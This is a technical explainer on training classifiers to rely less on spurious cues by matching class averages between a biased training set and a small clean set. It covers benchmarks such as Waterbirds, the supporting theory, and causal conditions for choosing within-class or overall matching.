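# Matching class averages between biased data and a small clean set to remove reliance on spurious features

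## Spurious cues, biased data and the small clean set

Matching class averages is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to rely less on spurious features. A spurious feature, or spurious cue, is a property of the input that goes with the label in the training data but does not define the class. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. If most waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water and most landbirds appear against trees, the classifier can label most of the photographs correctly from the background alone. A classifier that relies on the background will probably mislabel a pelican in a forest as a landbird.

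The method uses two sets of labelled examples. The biased set is the large training set, in which the cue and the label are correlated. The clean set is small, and in it the cue does not predict the label, apart from sampling error. For example, waterbirds are as likely as landbirds to appear against water. The clean set is normally much too small to train a deep network on, so the method uses it only as a reference for what the network computes from the biased set.

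### How an average hides a bad rule

The bird example is a widely used benchmark called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds got a water background and 95% of the landbirds got a land background. A group is all the examples that share one class and one value of the cue, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other counts in this table are approximate and follow from the 95% split.

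| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise its average loss on the training data, with no correction for bias. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images, and the objective does not specifically penalise relying on it. The result then depends largely on which rule the network learns more easily, and a large area of blue or green is often easier to pick up than the shape of a bill. *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with chairs. If every chair in the training data is red, redness is a sensible rule for recognising chairs. If some chairs are not red, and all of them have backs and legs, redness should count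 for less, but a network trained with ERM tends to keep the easier rule.

In their experiment with coloured digits, exceptions to the usual colour helped far more when they had another digit's colour. Each handwritten digit had its own colour in 80% of the training images. When the remaining images had the other digits' colours, the network recognised 97.6% of test digits that appeared in another digit's colour, compared with only 38.7% when the remaining images had colours that belonged to no digit. By the same reasoning, a waterbird in front of a forest would do much more to break the link between water and waterbirds than one in front of a studio wall.

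Waterbirds does contain useful exceptions, but there are only 56, few enough for a large network to memorize individually. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of a standard type, ResNet-50, which classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, their average accuracy was 97.3%, but their accuracy in the group where they did worst was only 60.0%. This worst-group accuracy is the field's usual measure of dependence on a cue.

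Average accuracy looks good because the exceptions are rare. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in the test average by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set. A network that misclassified all of them would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Those errors would matter more if the classifier were used on a camera in a forest, where almost every waterbird would be on land.

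### The representation and the matching penalty

A network of this kind has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an image into a representation, a vector computed at a chosen layer, usually the last hidden one. The head is the final layer, usually linear, that turns the representation into a prediction.

A backbone can learn a spurious cue even when the network isn't trained to predict it. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on coloured digits with the digit as the only label. The representations depended mainly on the digit when colour and digit were unrelated, but heavily on the colour when each digit had its own colour in 95% of the images. Correcting only the head would not change such a backbone.

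The class average is the mean representation of the examples of one class in one data set or group. Of the waterbirds that enter the average in the biased set, 95% have water behind them. In a clean set with evenly split backgrounds, half do. If the backbone ignores the background, the two averages should land in nearly the same place, and if it encodes the background they will usually come apart. The method trains the classifier on the biased set as usual, while penalising the distance between class averages that would agree if the cue had no influence. As a formula:

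total loss = classification loss + λ × (squared distance between the paired class averages, averaged over the classes)

The added term is the matching penalty. The penalty weight, λ (lambda), sets how much it counts relative to the classification loss, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The penalty depends only on representations, so it acts on the backbone, and the head then learns from the representations the backbone produces. The classification loss is still needed because a backbone that gave every image the same representation would bring the penalty to zero but be useless for classification.

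### Two versions of the penalty

The formula leaves open which averages to pair, and the answer decides what labels the method needs.

Version A pairs each class average in the biased set with the average of the same class in the clean set. It needs class labels in both sets but no cue labels in either, so nobody has to record whether each photograph shows water. Whoever assembles the clean set does need to know the cue, in order to balance the backgrounds. One drawback is that the distance reflects every difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to the cue. If the clean photographs came from a different camera, the penalty would also act on any traces of that camera in the representation.

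Within each class, Version B matches the average of the examples that have the cue with the average of those that lack it. It matches waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and does the same for landbirds. This isolates the cue more directly, but every example used in the penalty needs a cue label. The labels may cover the whole training set or only the clean set. If only the clean set has them, both averages come from few examples, and the biased set contributes only through the classification loss.

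Most published tests of such penalties use Version B with cue labels on the whole training set. For Waterbirds, that means 4,795 background labels, which identify all 56 waterbirds on land and provide far more information than a few dozen balanced photographs. Good results under those conditions are encouraging for someone who has only a small clean set, but they do not establish that Version A would do as well.

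Both versions match only means. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026), which tested a Version B penalty, warns that equal averages do not imply that the distributions are equal or that the cue has gone from the representation. For example, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water might have the same mean, but if the first group were widely scattered around it and the second tightly clustered, a suitable classifier could still tell them apart.

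### From domain adaptation to penalties on group means

Version A resembles earlier work in domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a classifier trained on one kind of data (the source) to a related kind (the target). *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the case where the target has only a few labelled images per class, sometimes just one. Many earlier methods aligned the two data sets as wholes, which does not guarantee that each source class aligns with the same class in the target. The paper's loss instead pulls source and target examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart.

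If the source is the biased set and the target is the clean set, the pulling term is close to Version A. Motiian and colleagues judged that so few target examples describe a distribution too poorly, so they used distances between individual pairs of examples instead of comparing averages. This allowed even one target image to be compared with all the source images of its class. Their concern also applies to a small clean set.

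Earlier fairness research also made comparisons within a class, as Version B does, with a sensitive attribute such as race or sex as the cue. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives each class its own adversary, a second model that learns to recover the attribute from the representation while the backbone learns to prevent this. *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when they are identical. It moves the features of every group in a class towards the class-wide features of an earlier and possibly biased model. Pooling the groups was expected to remove what was peculiar to each. Both methods need attribute labels on the training data.

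In 2021, Ahmed and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to misleading colours and backgrounds. They needed no cue labels because they used an existing method to infer which examples of a class belong to the biased majority and which to the unbiased minority. Their penalty, called predictive group invariance, matches the average predictions of the two groups but lets their representations differ. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues returned to comparing representations, also without cue labels. They trained one model in the ordinary way and used its predictions as a guide to the cue. They then trained a second model to give similar representations to examples of the same class for which the first model's predictions differed. They also proved a bound that links the distance between groups of a class to the gap between its worst-group and average loss.

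Penalties on the group means themselves followed in 2025 and 2026. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute a mean representation for every combination of class and cue. They treat the differences between means within a class as a spurious direction and penalise the classifier for weighting it. Deng and colleagues add a simpler penalty, the squared distance between the two means in each class, to several existing training methods. They present it as a simple member of an established family and do not claim the alignment idea as new. Both methods rely on cue labels across the training set, and neither takes its reference average from a separate clean set. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) describes a related method that infers two subsets of each class and fits both to one shared mean.

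### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

Much of the evidence on these penalties comes from three image benchmarks. One is Waterbirds, the pasted birds described above. Its validation and test sets split each class evenly between water and land backgrounds, so part of the validation set can serve as the clean set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since validation data typically come from the same skewed source as the training data.

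CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair and the spurious cue is sex. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. In the same 2019 experiments, ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues could make more images of waterbirds on land by pasting, but they had no way to make more images of blond men, so they kept the official data split. A clean set for CelebA has to be selected from existing images, which requires sex labels on at least the images being considered.

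Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) introduced UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks, when two spurious cues are present, the background and an object beside the car. Each cue independently matches the class in 95% of the training images, and the combinations of class and cues make eight groups. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the training set has 4,000 images per class, so only about ten images in each class have two mismatched cues. Li and colleagues found that methods that reduced dependence on one cue often increased dependence on the other, so a clean set for this benchmark should balance both.

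Worst-group accuracy from ordinary training on UrbanCars can also differ widely between papers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy on data distributed like the training set and 20.0% on the worst group, while Deng and colleagues report 97.5% and 56.7% with the same type of network. A gain from a matching penalty is therefore meaningful only when compared with ordinary training in the same set-up.

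## Why matching class averages reduces reliance on a cue

A representation with only two numbers is enough to show how the matching penalty weakens a cue.

### A representation with two numbers

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the cue c be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose the backbone turns each photograph into

r = (a·y, b·c) + noise

where the noise averages zero in every group. The number a is the strength with which the representation encodes the bird, and b is the strength with which it encodes the background. The cue agrees with the label in 95% of the biased examples and 50% of the clean ones.

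Every waterbird has y = +1, so the first number averages a in both sets. The second averages 0.95b − 0.05b = 0.9b in the biased set and 0.5b − 0.5b = 0 in the clean set. The two class averages for waterbirds are therefore

biased: (a, 0.9b)  clean: (a, 0)

For landbirds the signs flip but the distance is the same, so the squared distance averaged over the two classes is 0.81b². This does not depend on a, so gradient descent on the penalty alone shrinks b towards zero and leaves a unchanged.

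Training also minimises the classification loss, which on biased data usually falls as b grows. Suppose that near b = 0 each unit of b lowers this loss by g. The part of the total loss that depends on b is then roughly −g·b + 0.81λb², which is lowest at b = g/(1.62λ). Any finite penalty weight λ therefore leaves some of the cue in the representation, and doubling λ halves the amount. This assumes that the noise and the head's weights stay fixed. Otherwise, the network could shrink its whole representation and enlarge the head's weights to compensate.

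Version B of the penalty compares groups within a class. Waterbirds on water average (a, b) and waterbirds on land average (a, −b), so the penalty is (2b)² = 4b². It has the same minimum as Version A's penalty but is almost five times as steep.

### The cue-frequency identity

The same calculation works for a representation of any length, as long as the cue has two values. Take one class. Let μ₁ be the average representation of its examples with the cue, and μ₀ the average of those without it. Let p be the share of the class that has the cue in the biased set, and q the share in the clean set. Then

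biased average = p·μ₁ + (1 − p)·μ₀

clean average = q·μ₁ + (1 − q)·μ₀

difference = (p − q)·(μ₁ − μ₀)

The gap between a class's averages in the two sets equals the difference in cue frequency within the class times the gap between the averages of its two groups. For waterbirds, the frequencies differ by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and the group averages are 2b apart, so the gap between the sets is again 0.9b. After squaring, Version A's penalty is 0.45² ≈ 0.20 times Version B's.

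Most of the theory about these penalties concerns groups, so it applies directly to Version B, which needs cue labels. The identity extends it to Version A, which needs no background labels, because whenever p and q differ, Version A's penalty for the class is zero exactly when the two group averages are equal.

How strongly Version A discourages reliance on the cue depends on the frequencies. If only 60% of the waterbirds in the biased set had water behind them, the factor would be 0.1² = 0.01. Version A would then need a penalty weight 100 times as large to match Version B, which would also magnify the effect of any sampling error in the clean average.

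The penalty for each class depends on how much the cue's frequency within that class differs between the biased and clean sets. Suppose 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds in the clean set appear against water. The background then gives no information about the label, so the set counts as clean. But 95% of waterbirds in the biased set also appear against water, so their penalty is zero however heavily the network encodes the background. Only landbirds contribute to the penalty, because their frequency goes from 5% in the biased set to 95% in the clean set. With a binary cue and a biased set like Waterbirds, splitting each class evenly between the two backgrounds is the natural choice because it gives both classes a difference of 0.45.

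The derivation uses the same μ₁ and μ₀ for both sets, so it assumes that each group looks the same on average in the biased and clean data. If the clean groups have averages μ₁′ and μ₀′ instead, the difference gains two terms:

q·(μ₁ − μ₁′) + (1 − q)·(μ₀ − μ₀′)

A different camera, for instance, could produce such terms. The penalty pushes the whole sum to zero, but the sum can reach zero with the cue still present if the camera's effect offsets it. Version B avoids this problem when both its averages come from the biased set.

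### Equal averages and linear heads

Suppose training succeeds and the two groups of a class have the same average representation. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name for erasing a concept, such as gender, from a network's internal vectors. The paper also gives an exact result about what a linear predictor can still do with the concept.

Let r be the representation and z the property to predict. A linear predictor computes scores W·r + v, where W is a matrix of weights and v is a fixed vector. The theorem covers losses that are convex in the scores, such as cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. If r has the same average for every value of z, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores r.

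The proof is short. Take any linear predictor and look at the examples that share one value of z.

1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The group's average loss is therefore at least the loss at its average score.
2. Because the predictor is linear, the group's average score is the score of its average representation m, which is W·m + v.
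3. Every group has the same m, so W·m + v is the same output for all of them. The predictor's expected loss is at least the loss from always giving that output, which is at least the loss of the best constant.

The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If no linear predictor beats the best constant, the averages must be equal. A property is therefore useless to a linear predictor trained with cross-entropy exactly when its averages are equal.

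To apply this to the penalty, we restrict the data to waterbirds and let z be the background. A linear probe trained to predict the background from frozen representations of waterbirds can do no better than giving every image the same probability of water. *LEACE* also proves that every linear function of r then has the same average in each group, so the head's average score is the same for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

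In practice, some gap remains between the biased and clean averages. By the identity, the distance between the two groups' averages is this gap divided by the difference in cue frequency between the sets. The groups' average scores can differ by at most that distance times the length of the head's weight vector. For example, with a frequency difference of 0.45, a gap of 0.1 puts the groups 0.22 apart, and a head with a weight vector of length 10 could produce a score difference of 2.2. A small penalty value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the head's weights.

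The result holds within a class, but the cue can still be predictable across the data as a whole. If b is zero in the two-number model, the representation contains nothing about the background. Images with water backgrounds are still mostly waterbirds in the biased set, so if the classes are equally common, their first number averages 0.9a, compared with −0.9a for images with land backgrounds. A probe trained on all the biased data would predict the background well by recognising the bird, so a good score from it doesn't show that the penalty has failed.

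But equal averages over the whole data set do not imply equal averages within each class. One experiment in *LEACE* gave men's and women's biographies the same overall average in a language model's representations. The gender gap in a profession classifier's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier raised it to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because men and women within one profession could still have different averages.

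The theorem also does not cover nonlinear predictors. *LEACE* leaves open whether gradient-based training would satisfy such a constraint while still encoding the property entirely nonlinearly. This matters for a matching penalty because it trains the backbone by gradient descent. It matters less at the last hidden layer, where only a linear head follows. A penalty at an earlier layer is followed by several nonlinear layers, which could recover the cue from differences in spread or shape.

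### Equal averages with unequal error rates

Even at the last layer, equal average scores do not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", every waterbird on water scores 1, and half of the waterbirds on land score 5 while the other half score −3. Both groups average 1, but the head classifies every waterbird on water correctly and only half of those on land.

The losses differ too. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, a waterbird that scores 1 has a loss of 0.31. The waterbirds on land have losses of 0.007 or 3.05, which average 1.53. The loss is convex, so spreading a group's scores around the same average raises its average loss.

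A guarantee about the worst group therefore needs something stronger than equal averages. Zhang and colleagues proved one that uses distances between individual pairs of examples. Take two groups of one class, measure the distance between every representation in one and every representation in the other, and average these distances. Let D be the largest such average over all pairs of groups in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, for each class,

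worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·C₁·D + C₂·√(8·ln(G/δ)/n)

The other symbols are:

- B, a limit on how much the head's weight matrix can stretch a vector;
- C₁, the most that the loss can change per unit change in the scores;
- C₂, an upper limit on the loss of any example;
- G, the number of groups in the class;
- n, the number of training examples in the smallest of those groups.

The proof starts from the difference between two groups' average training losses, which equals the average loss difference over all cross-group pairs. For each pair, the loss difference is at most B·C₁ times the distance between the two representations, so the average over pairs is at most B·C₁·D. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. The gap between the worst group and the class average is a weighted average of the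 gaps between the worst group and each group in the class, so it cannot exceed the largest of those gaps.

Jensen's inequality shows how this relates to class averages. The length of a vector is a convex function, so the distance between two group averages is at most the average distance between pairs. Small pair distances therefore force the averages together, but the reverse fails. In the example with scores of 1, 5 and −3, the averages coincide while every cross-group pair is 4 apart. For squared distances the relation is exact:

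average squared pair distance = squared distance between averages + spread of group 1 + spread of group 2

where the spread of a group is its average squared distance from its own mean. In the example this is 0 + 0 + 16 = 16. A matching penalty reduces only the first term on the right, and the bound depends on the other two as well.

The bound is also loose when two groups have identical distributions. The gap in loss is then zero, but the average pair distance is still positive unless every representation in the class is at the same point. In the two-number model with b = 0 and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in each number, the average pair distance is about 1.8.

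The second term is larger for smaller groups. With the 56 waterbirds on land, two groups in the class and δ = 0.05, it is 0.73·C₂, where C₂ is the largest loss the bound allows for. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA it is 0.15·C₂. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the network was chosen independently of the examples, but here the network was trained on those examples and may have memorised them. It is safest to read the bound as applying to held-out examples.

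The theorem does give a reason to expect closer groups to have more similar losses, but it does not justify minimising raw distance regardless of other effects. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues compared minimising pair distances directly with using their contrastive loss, which also pushes different classes apart. Direct minimisation brought the representations closer together, but the estimated background information in them was much higher.

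### Worst-group error when the groups are Gaussian

With stronger assumptions, the group averages do determine the error. Park and colleagues derived a formula for a binary classifier and a binary cue. It assumes the following about the representations:

- Each of the four groups has a Gaussian distribution, and all four have the same covariance matrix Σ.
- Changing the cue shifts the average by the same vector Δ_spur in both classes, and changing the class shifts it by the same vector Δ_core for both values of the cue.
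- The two classes are equally common, as are the two values of the cue.
- The cue agrees with the label almost without exception in training, so two of the four groups are nearly absent.

Let β be the head's weight vector, and let ‖β‖_Σ = √(βᵀΣβ), the standard deviation of the head's score within a group. With the decision threshold midway between the two common groups, the formula simplifies to

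worst-group error = Φ( (|β·Δ_spur| − β·Δ_core) / (2‖β‖_Σ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Park and colleagues write it with a plus-or-minus sign, which selects the worse pair of groups. The absolute value does the same job. Error rises when the head's weights line up with the shift that the cue causes, and falls when they line up with the shift between classes.

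In the two-number model Δ_core is (2a, 0) and Δ_spur is (0, 2b). Park and colleagues also show that under these assumptions ordinary training produces a head proportional to Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + Δ_spur), which here means weights proportional to (a, b). Setting a = 1 and the noise's standard deviation to 1 gives these error rates:

| Strength of the cue, b | Error where cue and label agree | Error where they conflict |
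|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 25.1% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

As the penalty shrinks b, the error on waterbirds on land falls from 91% to 16%. The error on waterbirds on water rises from about 1% to 16%, because the head can no longer use a cue that was correct for nearly all of the training data. A successful penalty can therefore lower average accuracy on data as biased as the training set. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the data the classifier will be used on.

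At b = 0 all four groups have the same error, so matching the averages is enough under these assumptions. This works because the groups share a covariance, and two Gaussian groups with the same mean and covariance have the same distribution. The shared covariance assumption rules out the earlier example, where one group had a much wider spread than the other. Park and colleagues defend the assumption by citing work on the structure of deep representations, including the finding that variation within classes tends to converge late in training. It would be worth checking the spreads directly for a group as small as 56 images.

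Their own training loss changes how the head uses Δ_spur, whereas a matching penalty drives Δ_spur itself to zero, so its term in the formula vanishes for any head. Both approaches must also preserve the separation between classes. If the added loss reduces it, β·Δ_core shrinks and some or all of the gain disappears.

### Several cues and the counting of directions

The explanation so far assumes one cue with two values. With more cues or values, two data sets may not be enough to expose them all, because each class has only one pair of averages and therefore one difference vector.

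When a clean set balances the two 95% cues in UrbanCars, the background (c₁) and the nearby object (c₂), the penalty depends on how the backbone stores them. If it stores them in separate numbers, b₁c₁ and b₂c₂, the penalty is 0.81(b₁² + b₂²), and it removes both cues. If it combines them in one number, b₁c₁ + b₂c₂, the difference between the biased and clean class averages is 0.9(b₁ + b₂), so the penalty is zero whenever b₂ = −b₁.

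Gradient descent can end up there from, for example, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1. The penalty has the same slope with respect to both, so each step subtracts the same amount from each, and descent stops at b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5. The representation then encodes the object with its sign reversed. The stored number is zero when the cues agree and +1 or −1 when they conflict. It averages zero in both classes, so it no longer helps a linear head predict the label. However, any weight the head still gives it will distort the scores of images with conflicting cues. The classification loss can correct this only through those images, which make up 9.5% of the biased set.

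A single cue with three values can cause the same problem. Suppose 80% of the biased waterbirds appear against ocean, 10% against lakes and 10% against forest, while the clean waterbirds are split equally among the three backgrounds. The biased waterbird average minus the clean one is then 0.47 times the ocean average, minus 0.23 times each of the other two. This difference is zero whenever the ocean average is halfway between the lake and forest averages, even if those two are far apart.

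Work on domain generalisation, which means training on several data sets so that a model performs well on unseen ones, makes the counting precise. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) analyse a method called ISR-Mean in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. In their model, some features have the same distribution within a class in every data set, while the averages of spurious features change from one data set to the next. An invertible linear map combines the two kinds of feature to produce the input.

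ISR-Mean computes the average of one class in each data set. The stable features contribute equally to every average, so they cancel when one average is subtracted from another, and the difference points in a spurious direction. The method finds these directions by principal component analysis, removes them from the data and trains a linear classifier on what remains. E data sets give at most E − 1 independent differences, so the method needs more data sets than there are spurious dimensions to remove. Wang and colleagues prove that it then finds the best classifier that uses only the stable features, assuming unlimited data in each set and averages that do not duplicate one another's information.

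A biased set and a clean set make E = 2, which is enough for one spurious dimension. In the 2022 model, a second class adds no new direction, because the averages of the two classes are mirror images, as they are in the two-number model. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) drops this symmetry and allows k classes. Each class can then contribute E − 1 new directions, so the requirement becomes (E − 1)·k ≥ d. For five spurious dimensions, the method needs six data sets with two mirror-image classes, four with two classes that lack the symmetry, and two with ten classes.

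These counts do not carry over exactly to a matching penalty. ISR-Mean removes directions from fixed features, while a penalty keeps changing the backbone, which changes the difference vector. Training can therefore act on more than one direction over time, as it does when two cues occupy separate numbers. The counts still show why a penalty of zero is weak evidence when several cues are present. On Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues treat each background as a separate data set, so ISR-Mean uses background labels on training images, which Version A does not have.

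Differences in spread can reveal directions that the averages miss. The 2022 paper's second method, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance matrices of one class in two data sets. In the paper's model, the variance of the spurious features differs between the two sets, so the difference between the matrices covers all the spurious directions. Two data sets are therefore enough, whatever the number of dimensions.

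Within a class, a cue's variance normally differs between a biased set and a balanced clean set. A cue that takes the values +1 and −1 has a variance of 0.19 when it agrees with the label 95% of the time and a variance of 1 when it agrees half the time. In the example that ended at b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5, the cues contribute a variance of 0.095 to the stored number in the biased set and 0.5 in the clean set, although the averages are equal. A penalty that also compared covariances would therefore keep changing b₁ and b₂. But it would require estimating a whole covariance matrix from the clean set, and Wang and colleagues warn that with finite data ISR-Cov becomes unreliable when the variances in the two sets are close.

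## Deciding whether to match within each class

Both versions of the matching penalty compare averages within each class. A penalty could instead ignore the classes and match the average of all images with water backgrounds to the average of all images with land backgrounds. On a problem like Waterbirds, this overall matching removes information about the label. On some other problems it is the better choice, depending on how the data was generated.

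### What overall matching removes

Suppose a biased set contains 2,000 images, split equally between the classes, and the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 950 | 50 |
| Landbirds | 50 | 950 |

Suppose the backbone ignores the background and computes a single number, +1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird. This representation is ideal, but its average is (950 − 50)/1,000 = 0.9 on images with water and −0.9 on images with land. Overall matching therefore penalizes it by 1.8² = 3.24, because most of the birds on water are waterbirds. Within-class matching gives it a penalty of zero, since each class has the same average on both backgrounds.

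Training can lower the overall penalty in harmful ways. Suppose the number is a·y + b·c, where y is the label and c the cue, each +1 or −1. The two overall averages are then 0.9a + b and −(0.9a + b), which agree when b = −0.9a. The backbone can satisfy this by erasing the bird (a = b = 0) or by encoding the background with its sign reversed. In the second case, the number is 0.1a for waterbirds on water and 1.9a for waterbirds on land, so the model depends heavily on the background even though the penalty is zero.

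Pooling the classes also spoils the comparison between a biased set and a clean set. In the balanced example, the pooled averages of the biased set and of an evenly split clean set are both zero, however strongly the backbone encodes the background. In the real Waterbirds training set, about 23% of the images show waterbirds. If the backbone stored bird and background in separate numbers, the pooled averages of this set and of a clean set with four equal groups would differ by about 0.53a in the bird number and 0.48b in the background number. The penalty would then suppress the bird about as strongly as the background.

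*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) describes a way to match overall without this damage. It weights each example by P(y)·P(c)/P(y, c), which makes the cue and the label independent in the weighted data. In the table above, each common image gets a weight of 500/950 ≈ 0.53 and each rare one a weight of 500/50 = 10. Every group then counts as 500 images, and the ideal representation has a penalty of zero. Weighting also avoids splitting each small training batch by class, but a few heavily weighted images can make the estimate erratic. The weighted penalty was far more stable than the within-class one in the paper's experiment on detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, which used the patient's sex as the cue and batches of 64 images. Both penalties used cue labels on the whole training set.

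### Which way the causation runs

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive the choice from the causal structure of the data. They call a model counterfactually invariant if changing only the cue would never change its prediction. Ordinary data do not show what the same input would have looked like with a different cue, so nobody can check this directly. They therefore work out which statistical conditions an invariant model must satisfy.

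In some problems the label causes the input. For example, a film reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes text to explain it, and a classifier has to recover the rating from the text. The spurious feature might be the film's genre. Waterbirds has the same structure, since the species determines what the bird looks like.

In other problems, the input causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, and a classifier predicts the votes from the text. Here the cue might be whether the review is positive or negative.

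The link between cue and label can arise in two ways. Under confounding, a common cause affects both. For example, book reviews may be more cheerful than clothing reviews, and book buyers may vote more generously. Under selection, the chance that an example enters the data depends on both the cue and the label. For example, a data set limited to films with at least 100 reviews might include only the excellent horror films but most romantic comedies.

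The table gives the condition that an invariant model must satisfy in each case.

| Causal direction | Source of the link | Predictions must be independent of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label gives rise to input | Confounding or selection | within each class |
| Input gives rise to label | Confounding, no selection | overall |
| Input gives rise to label | Selection, no confounding | within each class, if the link is purely spurious |

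"Purely spurious" means that the cue and the part of the input it does not affect together contain all the input's information about the label.

When the label causes the input, the film's genre and the parts of the text it does not affect are connected only through the rating. Fixing the rating breaks that connection, so within-class matching is right. When the input causes the label, fixing the label can create a connection. Suppose a shop has 200 positive reviews, all of books, and 200 negative reviews, all of clothing, and half of each group are well written. Book buyers mark all the well-written reviews and half of the others as helpful. Clothing buyers mark half of the well-written reviews and none of the others. Among the helpful reviews, 67% of the positive ones and 100% of the negative ones are well written. A model that used only writing quality would be invariant to sentiment,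 but within-class matching would penalise it. Overall matching would not, because half of all positive reviews and half of all negative reviews are well written.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT with either penalty, using the MMD to compare distributions of predictions. Every training example had a cue label. On product reviews, each penalty gave the best accuracy under changed correlations when the data had the structure it fit. When the label caused the text, overall matching made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. They also used a benchmark for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words are the cue. Within-class matching raised worst-group accuracy considerably there, while overall matching did not improve on ordinary training.

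### Independent predictions can still change with the cue

The conditions in the table are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how far from invariant a model that meets them can be. Its simplest example has two binary variables and also applies to the bird classifier.

If a classifier recognises 50% of waterbirds on water and 50% of waterbirds on land, its predictions within the class are independent of the background. The data look the same whether changing every bird's background would change none of the predictions, because the classifier recognises the same birds on both, or all of them, because the birds it recognises on water are exactly those it misses on land.

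If a model has accuracy p on both backgrounds, the share of its predictions that would stay the same when the background changes can be anywhere from |2p − 1| to 1. At 90% accuracy, that share is at least 80%, but this lower bound comes from the accuracy. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions alone give no lower bound.

They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that the cue does not affect. If a change of scanner altered every pixel of an X-ray, only a constant function would be invariant. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models, but real images may still be among them. They leave open whether the result holds for models with non-discrete variables.

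This objection is a good reason to test invariance directly where possible, for instance by pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds. Veitch and colleagues ran such a test on reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry the cue. Changing the cue flipped 1.4% of predictions after within-class matching and 2.8% for the best model trained with overall matching.

### When the cue helps to read the input

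Invariance can also be the wrong goal. Puli, Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the best representation depends on the cue, which they call a nuisance (*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, 2021).

Their abstract example could describe two X-ray scanners, each used for half of the patients regardless of diagnosis. A visible sign agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images from the good scanner and is random in images from the poor one. A classifier that can tell the scanners apart can use the sign only on images from the good one. It is right 90% of the time on the good scanner and 50% on the poor one, or 70% overall, and its predicted probabilities are accurate on both.

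Within-class matching would reduce this classifier's accuracy to 50%. On the poor scanner, sick and healthy patients must have the same average representation, because nothing in the image distinguishes them. A penalty of zero forces each class to have that same average on the good scanner too, so the representation contains no information about the diagnosis.

Puli and colleagues propose a looser condition. It requires that, in data where the cue and label are unrelated, the cue adds no information about the label once the representation is known. A representation that records the scanner meets this condition. However, their training method uses a stricter condition that rules out such representations, because training with the looser one can get stuck in poor solutions. The scanner example therefore shows a theoretical limit of within-class matching, but their experiments do not show a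 practical gain from keeping the cue.

A more common problem is that a class may contain subtypes that correlate with the cue. If most waterbirds on water were ducks and most waterbirds on land were gulls, matching the two groups' averages would suppress features that distinguish ducks from gulls, some of which may be needed to tell either from a landbird. Matching a biased set to a clean set has the same problem because, by the cue-frequency identity, that penalty also depends on the difference between the two groups.

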